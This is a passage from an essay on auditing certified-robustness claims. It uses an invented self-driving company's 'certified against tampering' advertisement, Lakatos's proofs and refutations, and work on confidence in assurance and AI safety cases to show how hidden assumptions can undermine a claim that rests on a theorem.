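which is inside the ball. Adding the sign to an empty picture moves it equally far. If the vehicle gives the empty picture a certified label of "no sign", it is therefore certain to miss the faint sign.

Some of these cases are more likely to arise than others, whether by chance or because someone looks for them. In ordinary driving, the camera immediately sees images that are not among the certified photographs, and fog and mud occur without an attacker. An attacker using stickers can try several designs and keep the one that works. A rounding failure is less likely to happen by accident, but a dishonest company could arrange one because it supplies both the network and the certificate.

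The company should withdraw the advertisement. It could instead claim that when the vehicle marks a picture's label as certified, no change to the picture of size up to 0.5 would alter the label. To be certified, a label would need a lead greater than 2 plus the allowance for rounding. If the vehicle's chip uses 16-bit numbers, this requirement might leave no certified pictures, as happened in Murray's tests, and the company would then need more precise arithmetic. The company would also have to state that a certified label can be wrong and that the claim does not cover stickers.

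This restriction passes all three tests. It comes from the step that failed, since the old certificates did not apply to new pictures. The vehicle can check it, and the advertisement changes with it. Suppose instead that, after the vehicle misread a sign with a sticker on it, the company had defined a stop sign as a clean, undamaged one without changing the advertisement. That restriction would fail all three tests. Whether a sign is clean plays no part in the proof, which fails for clean signs too, and the vehicle would have to recognise a sign before it could check whether the sign was clean.

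The revised certificate does not show how often the labels are right, which is what most customers want to know. To estimate this, the company could test the vehicle on 1,000 new signs, drawn at random from the signs its fleet will meet. If the vehicle recognised all of them, the company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of such signs. A fleet that passes 50,000 signs a day could still miss up to about 150 of them.

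### Objections

**The list of assumptions never ends.** When one of the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue proposes turning every lemma into a condition, another asks sarcastically whether to include the lemma that triangles have three edges, and a third concludes that proofs do not prove anything. Leaving out lemmas that seem trivially true is risky, because the cylinder refuted two lemmas that had seemed so. But adding every doubtful lemma can make the theorem too narrow. The false lemma about removing triangles, for instance, would have left a theorem that applied only to the tetrahedron.

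An auditor therefore has to stop without being sure that it is the right time. It is reasonable to stop when nobody can construct a counterexample that ordinary use or selection could reach, as long as the audit records what it left unexamined. Counting doubts does not measure how complete the search was. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score based on the proportion of defeaters, or doubts, that have been resolved. A case with three of three doubts resolved may look better than one with 18 of 20, even if the only difference is that fewer people looked for problems.

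Some audits may take more effort than their findings justify. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two systems and left user studies for later, so their work does not show whether the effort is worthwhile. High confidence is also hard to reach. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment had seven parts, all necessary and treated as independent. Being 95% confident in the whole would require 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be about 70%.

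Barrett and colleagues suggest choosing which doubts to investigate first by how much damage they would do to the argument, how likely they are to be right, and how much work they would take to investigate. In the invented audit, the assumption about new pictures comes first by a wide margin. Anyone can find the problem by comparing the theorem with the advertisement, and that problem is enough to refute the advertisement. A proof about the whole vehicle would take far more work, and the company needs one only if it wants to promise that the vehicle will stop. *Assurance 2.0* similarly warns against piling up evidence "just in case", which can lead assessors to reject good systems.

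**The audit examines the claim that someone bases on the theorem.** A correct theorem remains correct however people describe it, and a researcher who states its conditions clearly has met the mathematical standard. But the company chose the words "certified against tampering" for customers who will never see the theorem.

The objection is stronger for unwritten assumptions, which experts may consider too obvious to mention. One of Lakatos's pupils defends hidden lemmas as a convenient shorthand for background knowledge. Another replies that people who rely on such knowledge think they know everything when they know nothing. Shorthand works between people who would fill the gaps in the same way. A verification researcher knows that a proof about real numbers may not hold for a 16-bit chip, but the engineer who moves the network to that chip may not know this.
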